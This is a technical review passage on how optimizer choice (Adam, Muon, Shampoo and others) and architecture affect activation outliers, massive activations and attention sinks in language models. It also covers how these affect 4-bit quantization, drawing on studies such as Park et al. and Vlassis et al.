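Switching from Adam to Muon but still training the embeddings with Adam, as is usual, reduced kurtosis by only 13 percent. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it by 80 percent, so using Adam at the two ends of the network has a large effect on kurtosis. Single-scale normalization lowered kurtosis the most of any single addition, from 1575.12 to 66.69, but only the full recipe kept it near zero throughout training. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they spread through the rest of it.

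These runs do not show that Muon is necessary, because none of them combined Adam with both architectural changes. Earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues suggest that Adam would still have caused outliers with the new normalization alone, but neither group used an embedding projection. A run with Adam and both changes would have been the most direct test of the optimizer's contribution.

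Adam's kurtosis may also be unusually high because of its learning rate. Park and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.005 for Adam, five times the highest rate in the comparisons by He and colleagues described above, who found that lowering the rate reduced kurtosis. (Muon's rate was 0.0005, but the two optimizers' rates are not directly comparable.)

Park and colleagues give the standard formula for kurtosis but don't specify whether they averaged it over tokens or pooled all tokens together, so their figure of 1818.56 could come from either kind of outlier. If they averaged, one coordinate must dominate the vector at nearly every token, because the model has about 2,000 coordinates and the kurtosis of a single token's vector cannot be much larger than that. If they pooled, a few massive activations could produce the figure. The OSP model's kurtosis of 0.04 means it has neither kind of outlier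 to any significant degree, since one massive activation at the first token would add about 1 even to an average over 2,048 tokens.

Kurtosis was only a rough predictor of the damage from 4-bit rounding. Using Muon for every matrix, rather than for only some of them as is usual, gave lower kurtosis but much higher perplexity after rounding. With the Hadamard transform, the model with a kurtosis of 1575.12 did better than the one with 66.69.

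### Results after a trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained the Adam baseline and the full recipe on 1 trillion tokens. Kurtosis in the OSP model stayed low throughout training. They present the result as the first evidence that Muon works at this scale, although Liu and colleagues had trained the larger Moonlight model on more data a few months earlier. Their new contribution is measuring outliers over a run this long.

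The table shows scores on some of the ten benchmarks, before and after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits.

| Benchmark | Adam, before | Adam, 4-bit | OSP, before | OSP, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 45.9 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 35.7 |
| ARC (science questions) | 59.5 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 45.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 64.0 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 23.9 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
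| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 56.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 | 49.8 |

After rounding, the Adam model scored roughly at chance, while the OSP model kept much of its ability on several tasks. The OSP model still lost nearly all of its mathematical ability and fell to chance on WinoGrande, a two-choice benchmark. Before rounding, it scored slightly lower than the Adam model on nine of the ten benchmarks. With only one run of each, it is hard to tell whether the recipe slightly lowers scores or the difference is random variation.

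The Adam model's collapse was not unique to its training settings. Park and colleagues rounded 12 openly available models of similar size in the same way, and their averages fell to between 26.2 and 29.3. Qwen 2.5, which had the highest average before rounding, dropped from 50.2 to 26.7.

The OSP model became less tolerant of rounding with further training, despite its low kurtosis. Between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, its average score before rounding rose from 41.4 to 44.4, but its 4-bit score fell from about 38 to 35.7 and its 4-bit perplexity rose from about 19.5 to 45.9. If the rounding settings were the same in both tests, something other than outliers made the model more sensitive to rounding.

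### Rotating a finished model

The symmetry of the residual stream also offers a way to reduce outliers after training. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream of a finished model and adjusts the weight matrices to match, so the output does not change. It also rotates the activations inside the feed-forward layers, parts of the attention mechanism, and the stored keys and values.

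The earlier vector, with one entry of size 30 and 999 entries of size 1, lost more than half of its squared length in plain 4-bit rounding. After a random rotation, the vector has the same length, but a typical entry has size about 1.4 and the largest about 4.7. The rounding step shrinks from 4.3 to about 0.7, and the error falls to about 2 percent of the squared length. Ashkboos and colleagues used such rotations to quantize Llama 2 70B to 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99 percent of its zero-shot accuracy.

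The related method SpinQuant learns its rotations instead of choosing them at random. GPTQ uses second derivatives of the rounding error to decide how to round the weights. Park and colleagues applied these methods to both trillion-token models and measured their perplexity at 4 bits.

| Method | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Hadamard transform in feed-forward layers | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
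| GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

With plain rounding, the Adam model's perplexity is 315 times that of the OSP model, but with SpinQuant it is only 9 percent higher. Preventing outliers during training therefore helps greatly with plain rounding but only modestly with a good rotation method. Later comparisons of Muon with AdamW disagree about whether Muon helps at all. The rotations prevent most of the damage to the Adam model without shortening its activation vectors or removing any dominant direction, so most of that damage must have occurred because large values were aligned with coordinates.

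According to *OffQ* (2026), activations still vary so much after rotation that 4-bit arithmetic throughout a model remains unreliable. Its proposed method concentrates the outliers into an offset shared by a group of numbers, and ordinary quantization can store that offset separately.

### Massive activations in released models

A few activations in released models are far larger than the outliers described by Dettmers and colleagues. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In Llama 2 70B, some exceeded 15,000.

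When Llama 2 7B processes a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer are massive. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last layers.

Sun and colleagues also applied Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier features to the same model and found ten, none of them in coordinate 1415 or 2533. In Llama 2 13B, they found 25, again with no overlap. This is good evidence that the two kinds of outlier can have different causes.

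The trained models depended on their massive activations, but only as constants. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero in one layer, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they replaced the values with their averages over many texts, performance barely changed. The massive activations therefore carry almost no information about the particular text and act like the fixed bias terms often added to a layer.

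### Attention heads with nothing to add

The need for such constants seems to come from the attention mechanism. An attention head computes a query vector for each token and a key and a value vector for each token it can see. The score zⱼ of token j is the dot product of the current query with its key, divided by √m, where m is the length of these vectors. The head's output is

Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

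The weights aⱼ come from softmax, so they add up to 1. A head that detects matching brackets, for example, has nothing useful to add at most tokens, but it must still distribute its full weight.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) proposed that heads get around this by placing nearly all their attention weight on an uninformative token whose value vector is close to zero, which makes the output close to zero too. In BERT, more than 97 percent of the outliers the paper found were at separators, full stops and commas, and the corresponding heads attended to those tokens in this way.

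They hypothesize that this behaviour produces outliers. For nearly all the weight to fall on one token, its score must be much higher than the others. For example, one of 1,000 tokens gets 99.9 percent of the weight only if its score exceeds the rest by about 14. Normalization limits the size of the vectors from which the head computes its scores, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce a very large value to create such a gap. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the gradient keeps widening the gap, and the outliers grow as training continues.

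To test this, Bondarenko and colleagues changed attention to make it easier for a head to output nothing. One of their designs, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips them back to it, so small weights become exactly zero. In BERT, the best setting reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and average kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Perplexity after rounding to 8 bits fell from 1,294 to 4.55, close to its value before rounding.

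Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result by giving every attention head one extra learned key and value that belong to no token. A small GPT-2 model with this change performed as well as an ordinary one but developed no massive activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler version, in which each head has a learnable sink score that takes up attention weight without contributing a value (*Abstention and Noise Filtering*, 2026). Softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues used with OrthoAdam, is the special case in which that score is fixed at zero.

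These experiments show that giving attention heads an explicit way to do nothing can make massive activations unnecessary, but not that ordinary softmax attention always produces them.

### Sinks with Adam and with SGD

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) separated attention sinks from large activations by changing the optimizer in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. They trained transformers with one to three layers on an artificial task with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one followed the character-pair frequencies in Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters (*t*, *e* and the space), the model had to copy the character before the trigger.

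In the one-layer model, the feed-forward layer learned the letter pairs and the attention head learned to copy. At trigger characters, the head was active and attended to the character it had to copy. Elsewhere it was dormant and attended to the first token, whose value vector was close to zero. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, where one head was active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. Removing that head's output greatly increased the loss on code but hardly affected the loss on Wikipedia.

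Guo and colleagues explain the growth of sinks by mutual reinforcement. If the first token has a small value vector, a dormant head does less harm by attending to it, so training raises the token's attention score. As the token receives more attention, training shrinks its value vector further, because anything left in it would disturb the prediction. In a simplified model, they proved that with a small constant value vector the score grows like half the logarithm of training time. The proof uses gradient flow, which is SGD with infinitely small steps, so sinks do not require Adam.

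In this task, large activations appeared only with both softmax and Adam. In three-layer models trained with Adam, the length of the first token's residual vector grew linearly throughout training. With SGD, the attention sinks remained but the vector stayed at a normal size. When Guo and colleagues kept Adam but replaced softmax with ReLU, which does not force the attention weights to add up to 1, both the sinks and the large vectors disappeared.

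The difference may arise because normalization gives a dominant coordinate small gradients, and Adam scales them back up. If the coordinate has size x and the rest of the vector has length 1, increasing x turns the normalized vector at a rate of 1/(1 + x²), which is 1 when x is 0, about 0.01 when x is 10 and about 0.0001 when x is 100. With SGD, x therefore almost stops growing, but with Adam it can keep growing at a steady rate. The same linear growth appeared in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model.

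The toy task does not show whether SGD would have this effect in a language model. Guo and colleagues did not train one with SGD, and proposed a test at the scale of GPT-2 as future work.

### Sinks without massive activations in the OSP model

Park and colleagues found the same combination of sinks and normal activations in a real language model. They searched for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. The Adam model had them at delimiters and similar tokens, and the OSP model had none. Many heads in the OSP model still concentrated their attention on the first tokens of the text.

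The two models produced these sinks differently. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few coordinates of the queries and keys held very large values, and most tokens other than the sink had negative scores. In the OSP model, the queries and keys were spread over many coordinates, and the scores were more evenly distributed around zero. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a sink score of 7 with other scores at −7 gives the same weights as a sink score of 0 with other scores at −14.

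The account of Bondarenko and colleagues requires only a large difference between scores, and the OSP model needs one too. Park and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this account, which they describe as relying on scores that tend to negative infinity. The results do conflict with a later step in the account, which holds that a large difference requires a very large activation. In a head with 64 coordinates, a score of 14 requires a dot product of 112, or an average of 1.75 per coordinate. Query and key entries of about 1.3 are enough if their signs match. A model can thus build a strong sink from many moderate values, as the OSP model seems to do.

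This part of the study is a preliminary analysis of selected heads, and the comparison again tests Muon together with two architectural changes. It shows that a model trained on a trillion tokens can have ordinary softmax and attention sinks without massive activations, but it does not show that Muon alone makes this possible.

Changes to the architecture can also reduce massive activations without eliminating attention sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a learned gate on the value vectors greatly reduced massive activations, but some attention sinks remained. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews the same experiments, on a 15-billion-parameter model. Giving each head's output its own gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the average largest activation from about 1,053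 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed massive activations by changing the position or form of normalization, and the sinks remained. Removing either phenomenon did not hurt their models' language performance.

### How a layer produces a massive activation

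*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also traces massive activations to particular layers. In Llama 2 7B, one early feed-forward layer adds the huge values, and a late one adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. For an affected coordinate, the early layer's output is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together, and only at the few tokens whose input points along s.

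Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in each model they studied, a single coordinate of this layer's input determines whether a massive activation appears. This fits the formula if s lies mostly along one stored axis. The stored coordinates would then affect both whether and where massive activations appear, as one would expect after training with an optimizer that favours those coordinates.

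Another line of work studies why training builds such an amplifier. Every later token that attends to a sink sends gradient back through the sink's value vector, so the sink can accumulate gradient from thousands of tokens. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) interprets massive activations as regulators of this gradient. This is plausible because the gradient passing back through normalization is inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) supports the idea with a study of Pythia-410M, in which a gate on the attention output reduced the concentration of attention, the excess gradient and the massive activations together. However, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of gating on training as poorly understood.

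These studies explain much about massive activations, but they vary the architecture, not the optimizer. The main evidence on how the optimizer affects massive activations comes from Guo et al., Kaul et al., and Park et al.

### Why OrthoAdam needed a different softmax

OrthoAdam and OSP both used single-scale normalization, but OrthoAdam also needed softmax-1, whereas OSP prevented outliers with ordinary softmax. Changing the softmax is therefore not the only way to prevent massive activations. The SGD models of Guo and colleagues, which also kept ordinary softmax, support this conclusion.

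One possible explanation is that OrthoAdam changes Adam's axes but not how far a single step can move the weights in one direction. The amplifier in Llama 2 7B depends on a few very strong directions in the weights. If a sink produces a persistent gradient in one direction, Adam's update can consist almost entirely of that direction, even in rotated axes. Muon gives all directions in the update about the same strength. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, an update concentrated in one direction moves the weights 45 times as far in that direction as an orthogonalized update with the same root-mean-square size. Muon would then build the amplifier much more slowly. SGD would also build it slowly, because its steps shrink as the activation grows.

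This explanation is untested, and the 100-billion-token runs suggest it is incomplete. With ordinary normalization, Muon alone had a kurtosis of 1575.12, so smaller steps in each direction were not enough to prevent outliers while Adam still trained the embeddings and each coordinate had its own gain. Muon also limits the size of each update but not the size the weights reach over many updates. The optimizer in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* addresses this by constraining the model during training so that its internal values stay within a stable range.

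The OrthoAdam results are also puzzling. With random axes for every matrix, a massive activation should point in a random direction and have a per-token kurtosis near 3. Yet in the longer GPT-2 run with ordinary softmax, kurtosis at the first token was 446, out of a maximum of about 768, so the activation was still strongly aligned with the coordinates. Some part of training must have continued to favour them. In the Llama 2 architecture, which is closest to that of Park and colleagues, OrthoAdam had almost no effect with ordinary softmax, possibly because of a mistake in the run.

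The two studies also differ in model size, training data and the embedding projection. Training the same model with Adam, OrthoAdam and Muon, each with both versions of softmax, would show which of these differences matters.

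## Whether fewer outliers make quantization easier

Park and colleagues' recipe removed outliers and made 4-bit rounding much less harmful, but it changed the architecture as well as the optimizer. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) changed only the optimizer. Their Muon models had the smallest outliers, but rounding harmed the largest Muon model far more than its AdamW counterpart.

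### Six optimizers at the same loss

Vlassis and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP with two less common optimizers, PSGD and Scion. PSGD, like Shampoo, multiplies the gradient by matrices that it updates during training, and Scion orthogonalizes its updates as Muon does. They trained models of six sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter and tried several learning rates for each optimizer. At the largest size, 1.5 billion parameters, they used only AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. The models had the architecture of OLMo2, an open language model, with one matrix serving as both embedding and output head.

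Before rounding, Muon gave the highest accuracy at every size from 350 million parameters upward. To keep this advantage from affecting the rounding test, Vlassis and colleagues compared models at the same validation loss, the lowest that every optimizer could reach. They then used absmax rounding to reduce the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits, with a separate step size for each token's activations and each row of a weight matrix. The table shows average accuracy after rounding on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33.

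| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo | SOAP | PSGD | Scion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.23 | 41.88 | 40.84 | 43.36 | 42.69 | 42.44 |
| 125 million | 45.15 | 45.23 | 45.68 | 46.35 | 47.39 | 46.04 |
| 350 million | 49.23 | 47.42 | 53.93 | 49.08 | 50.09 | 49.80 |
| 500 million | 55.17 | 50.60 | 55.65 | 50.91 | 54.01 | 52.14 |
| 760 million | 59.22 | 50.00 | 59.26 | 46.22 | 52.11 | 53.74 |
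| 1.5 billion | 62.51 | 47.75 | 63.88 | – | – | – |

At the two smallest sizes, AdamW had the lowest accuracy of the six optimizers. Muon fell below AdamW at 350 million parameters, and the gap grew to almost 15 points at 1.5 billion. At that size, the rounded Muon model scored lower than the rounded Muon model with a third as many parameters.

Ranking the optimizers by outlier size gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy after rounding. Vlassis and colleagues measured the max-median ratio (MMR) near the end of the network and averaged it over tokens. Muon had the lowest MMR and Shampoo the highest, but Shampoo had the best accuracy after rounding at every model size from 350 million parameters up. However, its lead over AdamW was only 0.04 points at 760 million, and at 500 million its test loss after rounding was the worst of the six optimizers. The evidence that Shampoo did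 best is therefore weaker than the evidence that Muon did badly.

### How rounding errors pass through a network

The MMR describes how hard one vector is to round. Vlassis and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the whole network depends more on how later layers change the errors from earlier ones, and they derived a way to measure this.

Let h be the vector that leaves module ℓ of the original model, and Δh the amount by which rounding changes it. A module here can be a linear layer, a normalization layer or another single operation. The change has two causes, since the module receives an altered input and may also do its own rounding. We could apply the new input first and the rounding second, or the other way round, and the two orders divide the blame slightly differently. Vlassis and colleagues average them, which gives Δh = a + b, where a comes from the altered input and b from the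 module's own rounding. The relative squared error is then

R = ‖a + b‖² / ‖h‖² = A + B + C

where A = ‖a‖²/‖h‖² is the inherited error, B = ‖b‖²/‖h‖² is the new error, and C = 2(a · b)/‖h‖² is the interaction between them. C is positive if the two errors point in similar directions and negative if they partly cancel.

The gain of a module is its inherited error divided by the total error of the module before it:

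G = A(ℓ) / R(ℓ−1)

A gain above 1 means that the module makes existing errors larger relative to the activations. For a linear layer with weights W and weight-rounding error E, the gain is exactly the product of two ratios:

spectral ratio = (‖W + ½E‖ / ‖W‖)²

alignment ratio = (cos φ / cos ψ)²

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The quantity cos φ is how far the layer stretches the incoming error, as a fraction of the most it could stretch any vector of that length. The quantity cos ψ is the same fraction for the original activations. The alignment ratio is therefore high when a layer stretches the error more than it stretches the original activations.

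Suppose a layer has singular values 10 and 1, and the signal is a vector of length 1 along the strong direction. An error of length 0.1, split equally between the two directions, gives a relative squared error of 0.01. After the layer, the signal has length 10 and the error about 0.71, so the relative squared error falls to about 0.005, a gain of about 0.5. The gain would be 1 if both singular values were equal, and about 50 if the signal lay along the weak direction instead.

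In the 760-million-parameter models, A accounted for nearly all of R with almost every optimizer. The spectral ratio stayed close to 1, so differences in gain came almost entirely from alignment. Muon had the highest gain in linear layers, while AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest, meaning their layers stretched the errors less. Vlassis and colleagues suggest that Muon's high gain may explain why rounding hurt it so much despite its small outliers.

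They do not explain why Muon's gain is high. One possibility is that its equalized updates also make the singular values of the weights more equal. In a layer of width 1,000 with one singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1, a signal along the strong direction grows tenfold while a random error hardly grows, giving a gain of about 0.01. A layer with equal singular values scales signal and error equally. A dominant direction could then produce outliers and also protect the signal from accumulated error. The measurements support this only partly, because AdamW's ordinary activations were the least aligned with the strongest directions of the weights.

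### How much the decomposition explains

The large share of inherited error is weak evidence that modules amplify error. If each of 50 modules adds a new error of 0.01 and passes on the old error unchanged, R reaches 0.50 at the end, of which 0.49 is inherited. That 0.49 is the sum of the new errors from the first 49 modules. The gains are better evidence of amplification because they compare a module's output with its input.

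R also gives more weight to large coordinates. Take a vector with one entry of 300 and 999 entries of 1. Rounding to 4 bits sets all the small entries to zero, but R is only about 0.01 because the large entry makes up 99 percent of the squared length. A model with extreme outliers can therefore have a low relative error in some layers even though rounding has set most of the coordinates in those layers to zero.

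Vlassis and colleagues also correlated three measures with accuracy after rounding in the 760-million-parameter models. The correlation was 0.62 for MMR, 0.70 for kurtosis and −0.89 for the final value of R. The positive correlations mean that models with larger outliers tended to do better, although the paper describes MMR and kurtosis as showing little or no correlation. Each correlation rests on six points, one per optimizer, so it must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the one for R does. R measures the damage directly, since computing it requires running the rounded model and measuring how far its activations have moved. This is easier than predicting the damage from the original model, which is how MMR and kurtosis are used.

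### Training with 4-bit rounding

Muon did much better when Vlassis and colleagues applied the rounding during training. They used a quantization-aware training (QAT) method called QuEST, which applies a Hadamard transform to the inputs and weights of each linear layer, clips the largest values to reduce the average error, and rounds to 4 bits. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

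| Optimizer | Full-precision accuracy | 4-bit QAT accuracy | Points lost | 4-bit parameter efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93 | 66.82 | 1.11 | 0.863 ± 0.003 |
| Muon | 69.19 | 67.08 | 2.11 | 0.852 ± 0.010 |
| Shampoo | 68.16 | 67.34 | 0.82 | 0.879 ± 0.018 |

Muon lost about twice as many accuracy points as AdamW but still finished slightly ahead because it started higher. (The published table lists the losses as 1.63 for AdamW and 2.11 for Muon, but the AdamW figure is a percentage of the original accuracy and the Muon figure is in points.) No optimizer was best at every model size. SOAP led at 125 and 350 million parameters, Muon at 500 million, and Shampoo at the two largest sizes.

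Parameter efficiency, written ρ, expresses the cost of rounding as a loss of model size. Vlassis and colleagues fitted the test loss L of each optimizer to

L = A′ / (ρN)^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, ρ is 1 for full precision, and A′, α and E are constants. Muon's ρ of 0.852 means that a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters performs like a full-precision Muon model with about 1.28 billion. The equivalent is 1.29 billion for AdamW and 1.32 billion for Shampoo. Scion had an efficiency of 0.856, SOAP 0.822 and PSGD 0.739.

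The first four optimizers are too close to rank with confidence. The ranges come from refitting the curve with one model size left out at a time, and Shampoo's range includes AdamW's value. Vlassis and colleagues never left out the largest size because the fit became unstable without it. Shampoo's advantage is small, and at 1.5 billion parameters, each training step took 27 percent longer than with AdamW and used 91 gigabytes of memory instead of 66.

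Muon's recovery under QAT shows that its 15-point deficit is not inevitable with 4-bit arithmetic. The recovery could come from the Hadamard transform, the clipping or the chance to adapt during training, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Why the studies disagree

In several earlier experiments, the model with lower kurtosis was easier to quantize. These experiments differ from the new one in other ways besides the optimizer.

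| Comparison | Precision | Other changes | Similar loss before rounding? | Effect of rounding on the model with smaller outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP and AdamW, 125 million parameters | W8A8 | None | No, SOAP's was lower | Much less harm |
| OrthoAdam and Adam, up to 1.4 billion | 4-bit weights only | Different softmax | Yes | Much less harm |
| Full Muon recipe and Adam, 1.4 billion | W4A4 | Normalization, embedding projection | Yes | Much less harm |
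| Muon alone and Adam, 1.4 billion | W4A4 | None | Yes | Both unusable |
| Muon and AdamW, 1.5 billion | W4A4 | None | Yes, by design | Much more harm |

The last two rows show similar results for Muon. When Park and colleagues used Muon without the other parts of their recipe, plain 4-bit rounding raised perplexity to about 10,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter Muon model of Vlassis and colleagues had a test loss of 9.725 after rounding, or a perplexity of about 17,000. The data and tokenizers differ, so only the order of magnitude is comparable, but both models were useless. The results for Adam differ. Park and colleagues' Adam model also became useless after rounding, whereas the AdamW model of Vlassis and colleagues had a perplexity of only about 43.

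The architecture may explain much of this. OLMo2 normalizes the queries and keys, as well as each layer's output instead of its input, which limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream. Query-key normalization and smaller layer contributions both reduced kurtosis under AdamW in experiments by He and colleagues, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by moving the normalization. AdamW may therefore produce milder outliers in OLMo2, leaving less for Muon to improve. Park and colleagues also used an unusually high learning rate for Adam and trained on more than three times as many tokens, both of which could have made their Adam model worse.

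Muon's poor results could come from the hidden neurons inside each feed-forward layer, which residual-stream measurements miss. W4A4 rounding also applies to these neurons, because they are the inputs to the layer's second matrix. They have a privileged basis by design, so an optimizer that treats all directions of the residual stream alike can still produce large outliers among them. The models of Vlassis and colleagues also use an activation function called ReLU², which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, so a positive input ten times as large as another produces an output a hundred times as large.

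Park and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Adding a Hadamard transform inside the feed-forward layers rescued their Muon-only model but not their Adam model, so most of the damage to the Muon model must have involved the hidden neurons, while the Adam model also had serious problems elsewhere. QuEST applies the same kind of transform, which fits Muon's much smaller losses under QAT. Vlassis and colleagues measured MMR in the residual stream after the last block, so it would not have revealed outliers among hidden neurons.

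Another difference is that Park and colleagues' full recipe changed the normalization gains and embeddings, whereas OLMo2 has a separate gain for every coordinate. The gains alone cannot explain why Muon did worse than AdamW, though, because the Muon and AdamW models both had them.

Outliers largely determine how much noise 8-bit rounding introduces, but 4-bit rounding adds substantial noise to every layer of any model, so the network's gain matters more there. Rounding a Gaussian vector of width 1,000 to 8 bits causes an error of about 0.006 percent of its squared length. Adding one entry of size 30 raises this to about 0.24 percent, or 40 times as much. Rounding the original vector to 4 bits causes an error of about 2 percent, even without the outlier.

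Model size also matters. He and colleagues tested SOAP at 125 million parameters. Vlassis and colleagues also found that SOAP tolerated rounding slightly better than AdamW at that size, but it fell behind in larger models. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), an early version of the paper by He and colleagues, proposed larger experiments with such optimizers as future work.

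### Why Shampoo had large outliers

In theory, Shampoo does not favour the stored coordinates, so its high MMR is surprising. The result appears to conflict with He and colleagues' findings, partly because the optimizer they called "Shampoo-like" was the rotated AdaFactor.

The version of Shampoo that Vlassis and colleagues used also stores an average squared gradient for every entry of a weight matrix, which the basic formula does not need. Some Shampoo software uses these averages only to match the length of Adam's step, which would hardly affect the symmetry. If this version instead uses them to scale each entry separately, it would partly share Adam's preference for the coordinates. The paper's memory accounting lists the averages but does not show how the algorithm uses them.

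The difference in MMR between Shampoo and Muon may reflect their learning rates as well as their update rules, because MMR rose with the learning rate under every optimizer and Vlassis and colleagues compared the optimizers at the rate that suited each one best. The two groups also measured different things, since He and colleagues pooled tokens and averaged over layers, while Vlassis and colleagues measured MMR at a single place near the output. But neither a high learning rate nor a different measure explains why any coordinate should stand out under a fully rotation-equivariant optimizer. Something in the Shampoo runs must have favoured the coordinate axes, whether it was the stored averages, the normalization gains or the training of the embeddings.

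### Learning rate and sensitivity to error

The harm from rounding depends on the size of the errors and on how sensitive the loss is to them. For a small change δ in the weights of a trained model, the loss rises by roughly ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Rounding errors of the same size can therefore do much more damage in a model whose loss curves more sharply.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured how rounding error changed during training in several open models. They mainly used GPTQ, which rounds only the weights, at 3 and 4 bits. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error stayed nearly constant for about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. They reproduced the pattern in a 160-million-parameter model, where the curvature of the loss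 rose at the same time.

At a similar validation loss, rounding also did less harm to models trained with a higher learning rate. Vlassis and colleagues found that higher rates increased outliers. A higher rate can have both effects because GPTQ leaves the activations in higher precision, where outliers do little direct harm.

The learning rate schedule could have affected the comparison at equal loss, because a faster optimizer reaches the common loss earlier, possibly before its learning rate has fully decayed. Based on the results of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, such a checkpoint should be easier to quantize. That would have favoured Muon, the faster optimizer, so it cannot explain why Muon did so badly.

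### Reducing outliers through the singular values

*S2D* tests the link between outliers and quantization while keeping AdamW as the optimizer. The method, selective spectral decay, shrinks only the largest singular values of selected weight matrices during fine-tuning.

The principal component dominance ratio measures where large activations come from. The output of neuron i in a linear layer is a sum of contributions σᵣuᵢᵣ(vᵣ · x), one for each singular value σᵣ of the weight matrix. The ratio is the share of the contributions' total absolute size that comes from the largest few singular values. For the largest activation in the fifth layer of CLIP, an image model, the ratio for the top three singular values was 14 percent. In SigLIP2, a more extensively trained model of the same shape, it was 95 percent. But the ratio stayed low in the first layer, and the two models differ in more than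 how long they were trained.

When up to three singular values account for at least 95 percent of the largest activation in a layer, the method adds a penalty proportional to the cube of each. A singular value of 10 then shrinks at a rate proportional to 100, compared with 10 for ordinary weight decay. The penalty does not apply to smaller singular values. To save time, the method recomputes the singular value decomposition only once every 100 steps.

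In SigLIP2, fine-tuning with this penalty reduced the largest activation in the ninth layer from 1,166 to 615. With or without the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, was 85.0 percent before rounding. After W4A4 rounding with a method called ERQ, accuracy was 73.0 percent with the penalty and 65.6 percent without it. With QAT at the same precision, the penalty improved accuracy by 3.9 points. With another rounding method, PTQ4ViT, W4A4 accuracy stayed near 4 percent either way, so smaller outliers helped little when the rounding method was unsuitable.

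These results are good evidence that reducing outliers can help at 4 bits, but the penalty may also change how the layers pass on errors. Applying the penalty to all singular values in every layer lowered W4A4 accuracy to 40.1 percent, far below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A flatter set of singular values is therefore not always better for quantization, which is consistent with the high gain of Muon-trained layers.

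The outliers were measured in the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers, where the symmetry argument about the residual stream does not apply. The main experiments test a penalty as a remedy and do not compare models pretrained with different optimizers. The evidence from language models is also limited. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the penalty raised the 8-bit score on school mathematics problems from 24.0 to 26.2 percent but lowered the full-precision score from 29.2 to 28.2 percent.

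### Small experiments with Muon in 2026

One apparently supportive result turned out to be an error. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a larger one, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. They reported that Muon reduced the damage from rounding on six of eight benchmarks. According to their correction notice, the training software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW without warning, so the comparison did not test Muon. Six or more wins out of eight would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. Repeated rounding of the same model also changed some scores by several points, which is a reason for caution about other small quantization tests.

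*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found almost no difference between Muon and AdamW in how much quantization raised perplexity. It continued the pretraining of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M with each optimizer, then rounded the weights to 4 bits using AWQ. In GPT-2, perplexity rose by 3.98 percent with Muon and 3.55 percent with AdamW. In Pythia, it rose by 10.96 and 11.12 percent. The extra training started from released weights and covered fewer than 400 million tokens, so it could not undo most of the original optimizer's effects. A version of Muon designed to find flatter regions of the loss reduced the increase in GPT-2 to 3.38 percent, a small effect in the direction that the curvature explanation predicts.

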